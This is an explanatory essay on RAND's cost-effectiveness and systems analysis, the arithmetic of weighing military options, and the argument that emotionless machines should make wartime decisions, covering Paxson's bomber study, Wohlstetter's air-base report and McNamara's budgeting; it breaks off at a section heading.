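# Letting computers weigh the costs and benefits of war: the RAND tradition and the claim that machines lack anger and revenge

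## What would it mean to let a computer weigh the costs and benefits of war?

Military analysts have used mathematics to compare weapons, targets and war plans since the Second World War. From the late 1940s, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed this work into a discipline. Its analysts calculated what each option would cost and achieve, and used computers for more and more of the arithmetic. Decades later, some roboticists and philosophers went further, arguing that a machine should judge better in war than a frightened or grieving person because it feels no anger and has no desire for revenge. The two ideas have separate origins, but both depend on what "weighing" consists of and how much of it a computer can do.

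### A bridge near houses

Suppose an enemy army moves its supplies over a road bridge with a row of houses near one end. An air force commander must choose whether to bomb the bridge tonight. The commander needs estimates of how likely a given bomb is to bring the bridge down, how soon engineers could repair it, how many people sleep in the houses and how far the blast would carry. Even perfect estimates would not settle the matter, because somebody has to judge what cutting off the enemy's supplies for, say, ten days is worth, and how heavily the deaths of the people in the houses count against that. Somebody also has to make the choice, whether that is the pilot, the commander, a minister who laid down rules months ago or, now, a program.

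Real bridges are no easier to judge. On 8 November 1993, during the war in Bosnia, a Bosnian Croat tank fired all day at the Old Bridge of Mostar, which had stood for more than four centuries. It fell the next day. Bosniak troops had used the bridge to supply their front line, and civilians on the far bank had depended on it for food. In *Proportionality in international humanitarian law*, van den Boogaard (2019) describes how the trial judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia split over the case, even though they had years to consider it and were not under fire. They accepted that military necessity may have justified the destruction, but a majority found the harm to Mostar's civilians disproportionate. The dissenting judge thought that a military objective "quite simply had to be destroyed", which van den Boogaard calls a plain misreading of the law. In 2017 the appeals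 chamber reversed the convictions over the bridge because it had been a military target.

### Estimating, recommending, deciding

A computer can be involved in the commander's decision to three degrees. It can supply an estimate, such as an 80 per cent chance that the bridge falls. It can recommend an option, such as using a particular bomb, from the north, at three in the morning. Or it can decide, and the attack goes ahead without anyone approving it. Software that estimates, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides is a *decision-support system*. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

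Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in what happens after a mistake. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something intervenes. When a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. But the difference between the two can be a single setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires at the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires on its own.

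Recommendation falls between the other two and covers a wide range of cases. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023) describes an imagined commander whose chatbot reports a truck in a suspect city block. The chatbot has already advised the artillery unit with the best calculated chance of a kill to take aim. It has found no civilian buildings nearby, though nobody has checked by hand. The truck is about to disappear, and the commander has a button to approve the shot. The commander formally decides everything, but in effect the program has chosen the target, the weapon and the moment, and has framed the question.

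Arthur Holland Michel describes the same narrowing in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). When software merges many steps of analysis into one output, the human role can shrink to accepting or rejecting a finished plan. Speed makes this worse, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure can leave human oversight more formal than meaningful. The software does not have to be sophisticated. Ukraine's GIS Arta program, which pairs each known Russian target with the artillery unit best placed to hit it, reportedly cut the time from detection to firing from twenty minutes to one. An architect of the Pentagon's AI policy told MIT Technology Review that the program was "just traditional software".

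Most military decision-support systems that use AI are still in research and development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), but some are already in use. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, reported that American forces used one to generate and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

### Buying, striking, going to war

Governments decide which targets to strike, such as a bridge, and what forces to buy. Far less often, they decide whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons. The table sets out these levels of decision against the degrees of delegation.

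| Decision | The computer estimates | The computer recommends | The computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What forces to buy | Predicts the cost of a bomber fleet and the targets it could destroy | Ranks rival fleets | Its ranking fixes the budget without review |
| What to strike | Predicts deaths in the houses | Proposes a target, a weapon and an hour | A weapon picks its target and attacks |
| Whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons | Forecasts the casualties of an invasion | Advises for or against attacking | Missiles launch without a human order |

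The RAND tradition fits best in the top row. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, Hitch and McKean (1960) treated defence as a problem of using scarce resources well: how much a nation has, what share goes to its security, and how efficiently the defence departments spend that share. RAND still gives advice of this kind. In *An Enterprise Cost-Effectiveness Approach to Decisionmaking*, Mouton, Bartels and colleagues (2022) urged the US Department of the Air Force to develop optimisation tools that compare options by their cost per effect.

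A purchase takes years, so critics have time to challenge the analysis. A strike may allow only minutes, but there are enough strikes for analysts to check predictions of blast damage against a long record. Decisions for war are rare and no two are much alike, so forecasters have little to learn from. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Britain's defence ministry used air operations over Iraq in 1998 and 1999 to estimate that the air campaign would probably kill about 150 civilians and injure about 500. For street fighting in Basra, it used experience from the Second World War and estimated between 200 and 2,000 civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard doubts that experience from the 1940s was still relevant. He also finds no corresponding assessment of the military gain in the official inquiry's chapter on casualties, and he considers a casualty estimate worthless without one.

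A program's success in one cell of the table is therefore weak evidence about the others. Someone could consistently welcome software that predicts deaths in the houses and refuse to give any program a role in a missile launch.

### Expected value, and what it leaves open

Two kinds of calculation recur in this history. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* takes the goal as given. *Cost-Effectiveness* (Quade 1965), an introduction written at RAND, defines it in the narrow sense as finding the cheapest way to meet a fixed requirement or getting the most output from a fixed budget. Quade's example is a family that has decided to buy a television and compares sets by price and picture. If the same family comes into money and must choose between a piano, a third car and a club membership, the hard part is working out what it wants. Quade called this broader inquiry *systems analysis*. At RAND that meant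 comparing whole military systems, including their bases, supplies and likely enemy responses.

*Cost-benefit analysis* measures gains and losses on a single scale to determine whether an action is worth taking. The commander can use cost-effectiveness analysis to find the least costly way to destroy the bridge, but needs cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to destroy it.

Both need what Quade called a model and a criterion. The model predicts what each option will cost and achieve. The *criterion* ranks the options; it is usually a quantity that the analyst tries to make as large or as small as possible, such as targets destroyed per dollar. Because the predictions are uncertain, analysts commonly work with *expected value*: they multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that a fallen bridge would delay enemy supplies by ten days, and that six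 people would die if the blast reached the houses. With invented probabilities for two bombs, the sums are:

- Heavy bomb: 0.8 × 10 = 8 days of delay; 0.5 × 6 = 3 deaths.
- Light bomb: 0.5 × 10 = 5 days of delay; 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 deaths.

The heavy bomb is better if the criterion is delay per flight, and the light bomb is better if it is deaths per day of delay (0.12 against 0.375). To decide whether either attack is worth making, the analyst needs an exchange rate between deaths and delay. Let *w* be the number of days of delay that one civilian death cancels out. The heavy bomb then scores 8 − 3*w*, the light bomb scores 5 − 0.6*w*, and leaving the bridge alone scores zero. The heavy bomb scores highest when *w* is below 1.25, the light bomb when *w* is between 1.25 and about 8.3, and leaving the bridge alone when *w* is higher than that.

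The predictions are the same in all three cases, and only the valuation changes. Analysts can check a prediction such as the 0.8 against the results of many raids, and with a better computer and better data they might revise it to 0.7. But they can't learn from those results that *w* should have been 4. Somebody has to choose *w*, and if nobody does so openly, the criterion still includes a choice that goes unnoticed.

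The analyst's values also enter the model through the choice of what to count. In discussing ways to eliminate guerrillas, Quade wrote that damage to uninvolved civilians must be counted as a cost because it may recruit more guerrillas. If that were the only reason for counting it, a death that recruited nobody would not count as a cost. Quade acknowledged that the method in general relies on human judgement to select the alternatives, the relevant factors and the numbers. The responsible official, he wrote, must then add his own judgement: "The decision must become his own."

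Expected value also averages outcomes that may be very different, which matters most for nuclear weapons. The heavy bomb's "3 deaths" is the average of two equally likely outcomes, six deaths and none. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that kills a hundred million people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of a hundred thousand. Whether a government should treat those two prospects alike is a value judgment.

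### Distinction and proportionality

The commander must also follow international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, and two of its rules apply to the bridge. *Distinction* requires the warring parties to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A bridge is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. This bridge probably qualifies because supply trucks use it. The houses remain civilian as long as families only live in them, and no military advantage, however large, permits an attack aimed at the families. The commander must therefore rule out any option that violates distinction before scoring the rest in the arithmetic above.

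*Proportionality* limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to nearby civilians. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), also found the rule in the general practice of states, in both civil wars and wars between countries. Commanders must apply it using the information reasonably available to them before the attack, so whether they complied depends on what they could reasonably have expected, not on the actual death toll.

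The rule gives no value for *w*. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gisel, 2018), a report on a meeting of military and legal experts, quotes an earlier tribunal committee that described the comparison as "between unlike quantities and values". It also quotes an Israeli military manual's acknowledgement that no set formula exists. The experts debated whether to count mental harm, displacement and the knock-on effects of an attack on the civilian side. The ICRC's position is that software may supply estimates of civilian harm, but a human being must judge whether that harm is excessive.

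The rule of proportionality can forbid a strike, but it cannot show that a lawful strike is wise. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force *could* lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it *should*. War on the Rocks gives an invented example in which intelligence has found an enemy commander who is responsible for scores of coalition deaths. Killing him would be lawful, but he is in secret ceasefire talks that would almost certainly collapse if he died, and he is about to move. The article concludes, "There is no algorithm that resolves this." That is slightly too strong. A program given weights for the talks and for his death would resolve it at once, but it could not show that the weights were right.

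### The emotion argument

The officers who decide that man's fate may have known some of the soldiers he killed. They may want him dead quite apart from any effect on the war. The *emotion argument*, whose best-known advocate is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, starts from this worry and runs in four steps:

1. Machines lack anger and the wish for revenge.
2. In war, these passions distort decisions.
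3. Removing them therefore improves decisions.
4. So more of the deciding should pass to machines.

A milder version of this claim is common among people who work on decision-support systems. Holland Michel reports that they see such software as a remedy for fatigue, stress and the user's emotional state. A RAND survey of Americans, described in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), included the statement that removing human emotions from decisions in war is beneficial.

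The bridge example shows why the argument is appealing. Anger might lead the commander to assume that the houses are empty, which is an error of prediction, or it might change the valuation. A commander who would normally set *w* at 5 and choose the light bomb might set it at 1 the morning after an ambush and choose the heavy one, even though nothing about the bridge or the families has changed. A program with a fixed *w* would give the same answer on both days.

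Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. A machine might feel nothing and still act vengefully, because it learned from vengeful human writing or because an angry official chose its settings. Anger might distort decisions in war less than people suppose, if fear, bad intelligence or deliberate policy does more of the damage. Even if anger distorts them badly, removing it might be a mistake if that also removes pity and guilt, which sometimes stop a soldier from firing. Someone who accepts all the claims about anger can still object to giving the decisions to machines. The machine may judge badly for other reasons, or leave nobody accountable for the deaths, and there are older ways to restrain an angry commander, such as requiring a second signature or a night's delay.

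## How did RAND turn choices about war into calculations?

Armed forces had acquired radar, long-range bombers and then the atomic bomb faster than anyone had learned to use them. The analysts who founded the RAND tradition were trying to solve that problem, not to correct for anger. The first scientists to work on it studied real battles, but their successors at RAND had to change the method because they were studying a war that nobody had fought.

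### From depth charges to imaginary campaigns

In the spring of 1941, British aircraft were attacking German submarines but damaging few of them. Crews set their depth charges to explode at a hundred feet because a submarine captain usually saw the aircraft about two minutes before the attack and could dive that far in the time. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat records and found that the two-minute figure was right on average, but pilots could not locate submarines at a hundred feet and almost always missed them. The submarines that pilots could still locate had spotted the aircraft late and were only about twenty-five feet down, so the charges exploded far below them. According to American Heritage's *The Birth of the RAND Corporation* (1983), the command changed the setting to twenty-five feet, and the results were so good that captured German crews thought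 Britain had a powerful new explosive.

This was *operations research*, which relied on evidence from recent military operations to predict what a change in tactics would do. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, analysts who worked on American bombing raids interviewed aircrew to compare the danger from fighters with the danger from anti-aircraft guns, and learned that bombers that dropped out of formation fared worst.

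RAND's early analysts had no past nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union to study. James Digby, who worked at RAND for forty years, wrote in *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a collection of essays by RAND staff, that history could teach them only a limited amount about nuclear strategy. While Blackett took the aircraft and explosives as given and looked for a better way to use them that month, RAND's analysts asked which aircraft, bases and defences the United States should buy for a war several years away, against an enemy who would be changing his own forces in the meantime.

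Warren Weaver, a mathematician who had run a wartime research panel and now advised RAND, wanted to know how far analysts could find "useful quantitative indices for a gadget, a tactic or a strategy". He called the quantity they were after "military worth". In 1947 he told a conference of social scientists, whom RAND hoped to recruit, that he assumed everyone in the room was devoted to "the rational life".

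### What the machines did

RAND did very little of this work on anything a reader today would recognise as a computer. Willis Ware, a computer specialist, writes in the RAND collection that RAND acquired an analogue computer in 1948 to simulate missiles and orbits. This machine represented quantities as voltages. Otherwise, its early studies relied on punched-card accounting machines. These generally performed only a few arithmetic operations per card, and programmers set up the later models by plugging wires into removable boards. In 1949 three staff members toured the likely manufacturers of electronic computers, and one of the three described the state of the art as "dismal".

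RAND therefore built its own computer in a basement in Santa Monica. The JOHNNIAC, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, began running in the first half of 1953. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the computer's original memory was unreliable for long computations, and RAND installed a better one in 1955.

These machines were useful because they could repeat simple steps many times. An analyst might want to know how many of a hundred bombers would get past three belts of enemy fighters. With the *Monte Carlo method*, the analyst gives each encounter a probability of loss, uses a random number to decide whether the bomber is lost, counts the survivors, and repeats the raid several hundred times to see how much the results vary. RAND needed so many random numbers for such work that in 1955 it published a book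 of a million random digits.

In the 1950s, RAND used computers only to produce estimates. People decided which options to compare, guessed how the enemy would respond and wrote the recommendations. RAND's war games were also largely manual. Its psychologists turned an old pool hall into a mock control centre to train air-defence crews. Marks on printed sheets stood in for radar blips, and airmen plotted the tracks by hand on plastic boards. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* describes the organisation as devoted to pencil-and-paper research.

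### Paxson's bombers

RAND's first big demonstration of systems analysis went badly. In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike against it. Edwin Paxson, the mathematician who gave systems analysis its name, led the study. Banzhaf (2013) reconstructs the work in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*. Paxson's team looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage with a fixed budget and a fixed stock of fissile material. They used hundreds of equations to compare more than 400,000 configurations. To model clashes between bombers and fighters, they first simulated aerial manoeuvres in a special research room. They finished in 1950, three years before RAND's JOHNNIAC computer ran, and the study's computing needs were one reason RAND built the machine.

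The best-scoring force consisted of large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller aircraft. Many would carry no nuclear weapon and serve only as decoys to overwhelm the Soviet defences. Losses would be high, but the bombs would reach their targets.

Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, partly about the predictions. Paxson had assumed that the United States would get only one strike and that bombers would fly only from North America, although real plans included refuelling at forward bases. Both assumptions favoured propeller aircraft over the jets that the Air Force wanted. The models of air combat also predicted kill rates of 60 per cent, while experience in the Second World War suggested about 2 per cent.

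The other complaint was about the study's criterion, which, according to Banzhaf, gave no weight to the lives of aircrew. Suppose, as an invented example, that propeller bombers can destroy a set of targets for $60 million with the loss of 40 airmen, and jets can do it for $80 million with the loss of 10. If lives carry no weight, the propeller bombers are the better choice because they are $20 million cheaper. But the jets save 30 lives, so they become the better choice if the analyst values each life at more than about $670,000.

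Banzhaf notes in a footnote that Paxson's team also ran three alternative models. One minimised the money spent per unit of damage, another the tonnage of aircraft lost, and the third the number of lives lost. The study therefore did not ignore the crews entirely, although their lives had no weight in the objective behind its recommendation. Lives were the only cost in the third alternative model, but the study had no rate for trading them against the main objective, as *w* does in the bridge example.

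RAND's economists took up that problem, and Jack Hirshleifer wrote internal memoranda about it almost at once. He pointed out that the fixed stock of fissile material was an artificial limit, since the government could buy more over several years. Paxson's team had ended up with plenty of money and too few bombs, so it had put the surplus money into decoys that served only as targets.

A usable way of pricing lives came much later, in 1968, when Thomas Schelling, an economist with close ties to RAND, proposed asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose a clean-air rule in a city of a million people lowers each person's risk by one in 500,000, which saves two lives on average. If each resident would pay $10 for that reduction, together they would pay $10 million, or $5 million for each life saved. Governments now routinely use this "value of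 a statistical life" in cost-benefit analysis. The method relies on the people who bear the risk to say what avoiding it is worth to them, so it suits residents who breathe the air better than a pilot under orders, and does not suit people living near the target at all.

### Four distances

The study that made RAND's reputation used simpler mathematics. In 1951 the Air Force asked for help choosing sites for new overseas bomber bases. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) broadened the question to how much of the whole bomber force would survive long enough to fight.

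The force planned for 1956 consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium jet bombers. A B-47 could strike a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. Under the existing plan, most of the bombers would stay in the United States in peacetime and move to overseas bases when war began.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues argued that the merit of any base depended on four distances:

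- **To the target.** Extra range was expensive. For a B-47 refuelled by tanker aircraft, the cost at 3,600 nautical miles was three times the cost at its natural range, and at 5,200 it was ten times.
- **To a good entry point into Soviet airspace.** Bombers that could come from the south could fly under cover of darkness, when few Soviet fighters could operate. If all the bombers came by the short northern routes, the Soviet air force could concentrate its fighters there.
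- **To the source of supply.** Running a wing of bombers from a permanent overseas base in peacetime cost over 50 per cent more than running it at home.
- **To the enemy's own bombers.** A base close enough to attack from easily was also easy to attack.

Nobody could improve all four at once, because moving a base away from Soviet bombers also moved it away from its targets. The analysts therefore compared complete systems with the same bombers and home bases, and calculated how much each system would cost to do the same job.

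| Base system | How the bombers reach their targets | Finding by Wohlstetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | They operate from bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost against a weak Soviet attack, steeply rising cost against a stronger one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | They operate from bases abroad but farther back | The worst result: expensive range and vulnerable bombers |
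| American bases with air refuelling | Tankers refuel them in flight | Safer bombers, but most of the budget goes on tankers |
| American bases with ground refuelling | They land briefly at overseas bases to take on fuel | The lowest cost, and little change when the Soviet attack is stronger |

The calculation was for a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. Refuelling the bombers in the air would cost 3.2 times as much as refuelling them on the ground. Most of the difference came from the cost of extending the bombers' range, which was about six times as high with tankers. Air refuelling would also lead to more bombers being lost to Soviet fighters.

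The recommended system worked because bombers would spend only two or three hours at a fuel depot near Soviet territory instead of being based there. They would land at irregular times, and dummy aircraft and false landings would make them even harder to catch on the ground. An empty depot with a runway is hard to destroy and not worth many atomic bombs. Even with the depots' defences and expected damage included, the system was cheaper than a fleet of tankers.

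### How far to trust 320 per cent

Several things could have made that figure misleading, and the analysts tested for some of them. They compared the systems under a Soviet attack with 30 atomic bombs and 200 bombers, then under one with 120 bombs and 400 bombers. At the higher level, the advanced overseas system became as expensive as the air-refuelled one. They also tried a case in which American planners had prepared for one level of attack and met a stronger one. Their recommendation held up well in these tests, and they treated that as a reason to prefer it, since nobody knew what forces the Soviet Union would have in 1956.

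They also made some assumptions that favoured the options they rejected. The 320 per cent figure leaves out bombers that would be lost or turn back because of failures in repeated in-flight refuelling. They also let the air-refuelled force hold some bombers in reserve to save on tankers, although Air Force doctrine was to send nearly all of them. If an option still loses under favourable assumptions, the case against it is stronger than the number alone suggests. This way of arguing matters more than the precise figure, which rested on guesses about Soviet fighters two years ahead.

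Other limits were harder to overcome. Most of the campaign calculations used a single set of targets, and Wohlstetter and his colleagues conceded that overseas bases would do better if the aim were to slow an advancing army. They treated politics only as a restriction on where bases could go, and judged that the choice of sites was wide enough to insure against political mishaps. They left economic and military aid to allies out of the costs. They expected that for ten years missiles would not change their conclusions about range. Two months before their report, a colleague at RAND, Bruno Augenstein, had outlined an intercontinental missile programme, which the Air Force began in 1955.

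R-266 recommended slightly fewer tankers than the Air Force had planned, and it notes that Air Force plans were already moving towards ground refuelling for some of the medium bombers. Carl Builder, in the RAND collection, exaggerates the report's influence when he presents it as a radical proposal that the analysts forced on a reluctant service, and he misremembers it as calling for greater reliance on long-range bombers and tankers. Its more lasting contribution was to shift attention from how many bombers the United States had to how many would be left after a Soviet attack. Other histories of RAND agree that it helped turn American strategy towards a force that could survive such an attack and strike back.

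### Crews as a constraint

Four years after Paxson's study, aircrew had a place in the calculation, though they still had no price. In comparing flight paths, Wohlstetter and colleagues found that longer routes around the Soviet defences lost fewer bombers and so reduced the force needed to give crews an "acceptable" chance of survival. Crew survival had become a *constraint*, a condition that an option must meet before its cost is considered. In outline, the problem was:

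- minimise the cost of the campaign,
- provided that it destroys 80 per cent of the targets,
- and provided that each crew's chance of survival is at least *p*.

This ruled out the kind of answer that had embarrassed Paxson, because a plan that treated crews as expendable would fail the last condition however cheap it was. Commanders could discuss an acceptable level of risk without putting a value on an airman's life.

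The constraint still implies a price for an airman's life, and anyone can work it out. Suppose that raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.85 would add $200 million to the cost of the campaign and save 100 airmen. A planner deciding whether to raise it is deciding whether saving an airman is worth $2 million. The constraint moves that valuation out of the formula and into the choice of *p*. That may be the right place for it, because a commander can defend the choice better than a mathematician can, but only if somebody realises that choosing *p* means putting a value on lives. The civilian-casualty limits that armies adopted later have the same structure.

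### An alarm that needs no commander

R-266 also proposes letting a calculation start a military action by itself. If a Soviet attack caught the bombers on their American bases without adequate warning, the United States could lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers. With adequate warning, crews could fly them away, and the loss would fall below 20 per cent. Both estimates assume 120 Soviet bombs used against the bomber force. But eighteen of the thirty home bases were so near a coast or the Canadian border that they would have less than two hours' warning, and some would have less than one. If officers spent half an hour debating what the radar showed, they might lose most of the force.

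Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore suggested that evacuation should begin automatically. Radar operators were always tracking some aircraft they could not identify. A continuous statistical evaluation of these aircraft would trigger a warning, and with it the evacuation, when the pattern became suspicious enough. The analysts wanted the threshold set below the level for a full air-defence alert, which would disrupt civilian life. They thought the warning might go off two or three times a year, which would give the crews practice.

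An expected-value calculation shows why a low threshold made sense. Let *q* be the probability that an attack is under way, *L* the loss that evacuation would prevent and *c* the cost of evacuating when there is no attack. Evacuation is worthwhile when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*, that is, when *q* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *L*). About three-quarters of the 1,600 medium bombers, or 1,200, would be at home. If warning cuts losses from 80 to 20 per cent, *L* is 720 bombers. If a false alarm costs as much as one bomber in fuel and accidents, the bombers should take off whenever the chance of an attack is greater than about one in 700.

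The same formula gives a very different threshold for an attack. A mistaken evacuation ends when the aircraft land again, but a mistaken nuclear attack may start the war that the force exists to prevent. If that mistake is a thousand times worse than missing a chance to strike, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent certainty, which no statistical reading of radar tracks could provide.

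R-266 therefore recommended separating the plan for evacuating the bombers from the plan for sending them to attack, which the existing arrangements combined. Under those arrangements, crews with enough warning were to load a month's equipment and fly straight to their wartime bases overseas. If time was short, they were just to get the aircraft into the air and wait. Under the new proposal, the bombers would take off to safety on an alarm, and what they did next would be decided separately. The analysts were willing to automate a decision when delay was disastrous and a mistake was easy to undo. Those two conditions are a better test for automation than whether machines can be trusted in general.

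### The criterion problem

The difficulty that had caused Paxson's study to fail became known at RAND as the "criterion problem". An analyst can rarely measure what a government wants, such as security, and must choose a measurable substitute. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, and his colleague Roland McKean made the problem central to their 1960 book on the economics of defence.

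The criterion "the most damage at the least cost" is logically impossible to meet, because the least cost is zero, and spending nothing does no damage. The ratio of damage to cost can be calculated, but it hides the scale of each plan. Suppose one plan destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 60 for $8 billion. The small plan destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the large one 7.5. If crippling the enemy's war industry requires destroying 50 targets, the small plan is useless despite its better ratio. Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids these problems by fixing either the task or the budget.

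R-266 compared the air-refuelled system with the recommended one in two ways. For the same task, the air-refuelled system cost more than three times as much. For the same budget, it destroyed fewer targets, and this gap was even wider than the gap in cost. Once a raid is large enough to saturate the defences, each extra bomber adds more than its share of damage, and money spent on tankers can't be used to buy those extra bombers.

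Some criteria are logically sound but measure the wrong thing. In a 1958 outline, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter sorted criteria by how broad they were. An engineer who maximises a single feature of an aircraft, such as its speed, is using too narrow a criterion. If a general sets out to maximise national security, his criterion is too broad to help him choose between two bases. Analysts have to use criteria in between, and Wohlstetter called those in the air-base study useful but not final.

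The share of Soviet industry destroyed is a criterion of this kind. R-266 compares dollars with targets and leaves out the deaths of Soviet civilians, which is a serious gap. Others at RAND had already estimated those deaths. In the winter of 1951–52, Hitch and three colleagues secretly worked out the effects of the hydrogen bomb by laying circles of damage over maps. They found that 55 of the largest bombs would destroy the fifty biggest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Even attacks designed to hit industry and spare civilians would kill ten or eleven million. American Heritage reports that one of the four, the engineer James Lipp, could not bear the work and left after three weeks. The death toll was an output of the calculation, and it could not change which option came out best unless somebody included it in the criterion.

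### Did rules displace judgement?

Paul Erickson, Judy Klein and four other scholars argued in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013) that places like RAND changed what educated people meant by being rational. An older idea of reason had included judgement, such as recognising when an unusual case does not fit the normal rule. During the Cold War, they argue, many social scientists and strategists replaced this idea with a narrower one, in which being rational meant following formal rules that gave a single answer no matter who applied them. Ideally, the rules would be explicit enough for a machine to apply.

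Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the clearest example. RAND's mathematicians studied it intensively. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects separately. Suppose that each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each suspect serves less time by talking, whether the other stays silent (no time instead of one year) or talks (five years instead of ten). So both talk and serve five years, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. Applying this rule requires no judgement, and some strategists have analysed the arms race in the same way. But someone must first reduce the whole situation to years in prison, and the answer may change if a suspect also cares what happens to his friend.

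Paxson's study and Weaver's talk of the rational life fit this account well. By the early 1980s RAND was designing war games in which programs could stand in for heads of state. But RAND's analysts also gave many warnings, from early on, that fit the account less well. In 1950, after the Air Force had rejected Paxson's results, Edward Barlow shortened the proposal for RAND's next big study. He wrote that the great danger of systems analysis was that factors which analysts could not yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration". In the same year as the air-base report, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned in an internal paper, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, that systems analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions in which people used them changed.

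RAND also taught some of this caution. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, whose lectures became *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957), wrote a companion paper on ten common pitfalls. One was "modelism", which meant becoming more interested in the model than in the real world. In 1955 and 1959 RAND gave officers and civilian officials a five-day course on the method, which Edward Quade later edited into a book. Quade insisted that the official must add his own judgement. He drew this view from experience, having been Paxson's assistant and written the hurried follow-up to the failed bomber study.

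These warnings rule out the strongest version of the historians' thesis, that RAND's analysts believed a formula could replace the person who decides. Nor did a set procedure produce their best work, such as the idea of using overseas bases only for refueling. Wohlstetter's outline describes systems analysis as "constructive, not judicial", by which he meant that the analyst's main task is to invent a better option rather than judge the existing ones.

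A weaker version of the thesis still holds. Fisher and Walker, in *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*, say that systems analysis was meant to sharpen decision-makers' intuition and judgement, but acknowledge that typical studies of the 1950s handled political, psychological and organisational effects poorly and often left them out. An analyst who warns readers about missing factors but presents a ranking without them leaves readers to make the correction with no means of doing so. An Air Force general could not work out from Barlow's caution how much to take off the 320 per cent for the chance that an ally might close its bases. The people who had done the calculations knew which numbers were uncertain, but someone who received only the ranking did not. In 1961 Robert McNamara took Hitch and several of his colleagues into the Pentagon, where far more people would receive such rankings.

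## What happened when the calculations guided the Pentagon and the war in Vietnam?

Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, became secretary of defense in January 1961 and wanted better grounds for choosing among the armed services' requests. Hitch became his comptroller, in charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, later led a new systems analysis office. He and Henry Rowen, also of RAND, had just written *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961) for professional economists. The press called the newcomers the "Whiz Kids". They were young and sometimes tactless, and American Heritage reports that they made enemies but contributed to important decisions on military spending under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

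### Budgeting by purpose

Before 1961 the Army, Navy and Air Force each received a share of the defense money and drew up a budget for the coming year under headings such as personnel, procurement and construction. Congress could see what the Navy spent on pay, but it could not easily tell what the country spent on forces to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because the Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's bombers were in different budgets.

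Hitch's reform was the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith (1971), who had both worked in the systems analysis office, describe its use and the quarrels over it. In the planning stage, officials and military chiefs worked out what the forces had to be able to do. In the programming stage, they grouped forces by purpose, regardless of which service owned them, and projected the cost of each group for several years ahead, including the cost of running a weapon after buying it. In the budgeting stage, they turned the first year of that programme into a request to Congress. Projecting costs years ahead made it harder to start a project that was cheap at first and ruinous later. But Congress still voted the money a year at a time. When McNamara left in 1968, according to Time's *McNamara's Legacy*, his plans reached into the next decade and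 Congress was already preparing to trim them.

The Air Force's Minuteman missile and the Navy's Polaris had the same job, so analysts could now compare them directly. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a paper prepared for the 1968 budget, gave the cost over ten years of each thousand pounds of payload:

| What the money buys | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
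|---|---|---|
| Payload in the inventory | $4.5 million | $14.2 million |
| Payload on alert and reliable | $6.2 million | $31.8 million |
| Payload that survives a light Soviet attack | $6.9 million | $31.8 million |
| Payload that survives a heavy Soviet attack | $62.0 million | $31.8 million |

Minuteman looks cheaper than Polaris until the last row, where it costs almost twice as much, because Soviet missiles could hit a silo but not a submarine hidden at sea. RAND's air-base study reasoned the same way, counting the weapons that would be left after an attack. McNamara could not work out from these figures how heavy the attack would be, and he kept both kinds of missile. In the same paper he turned down a request from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for $333 million worth of devices to help Polaris warheads get past Soviet defences.

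### How much destruction was enough

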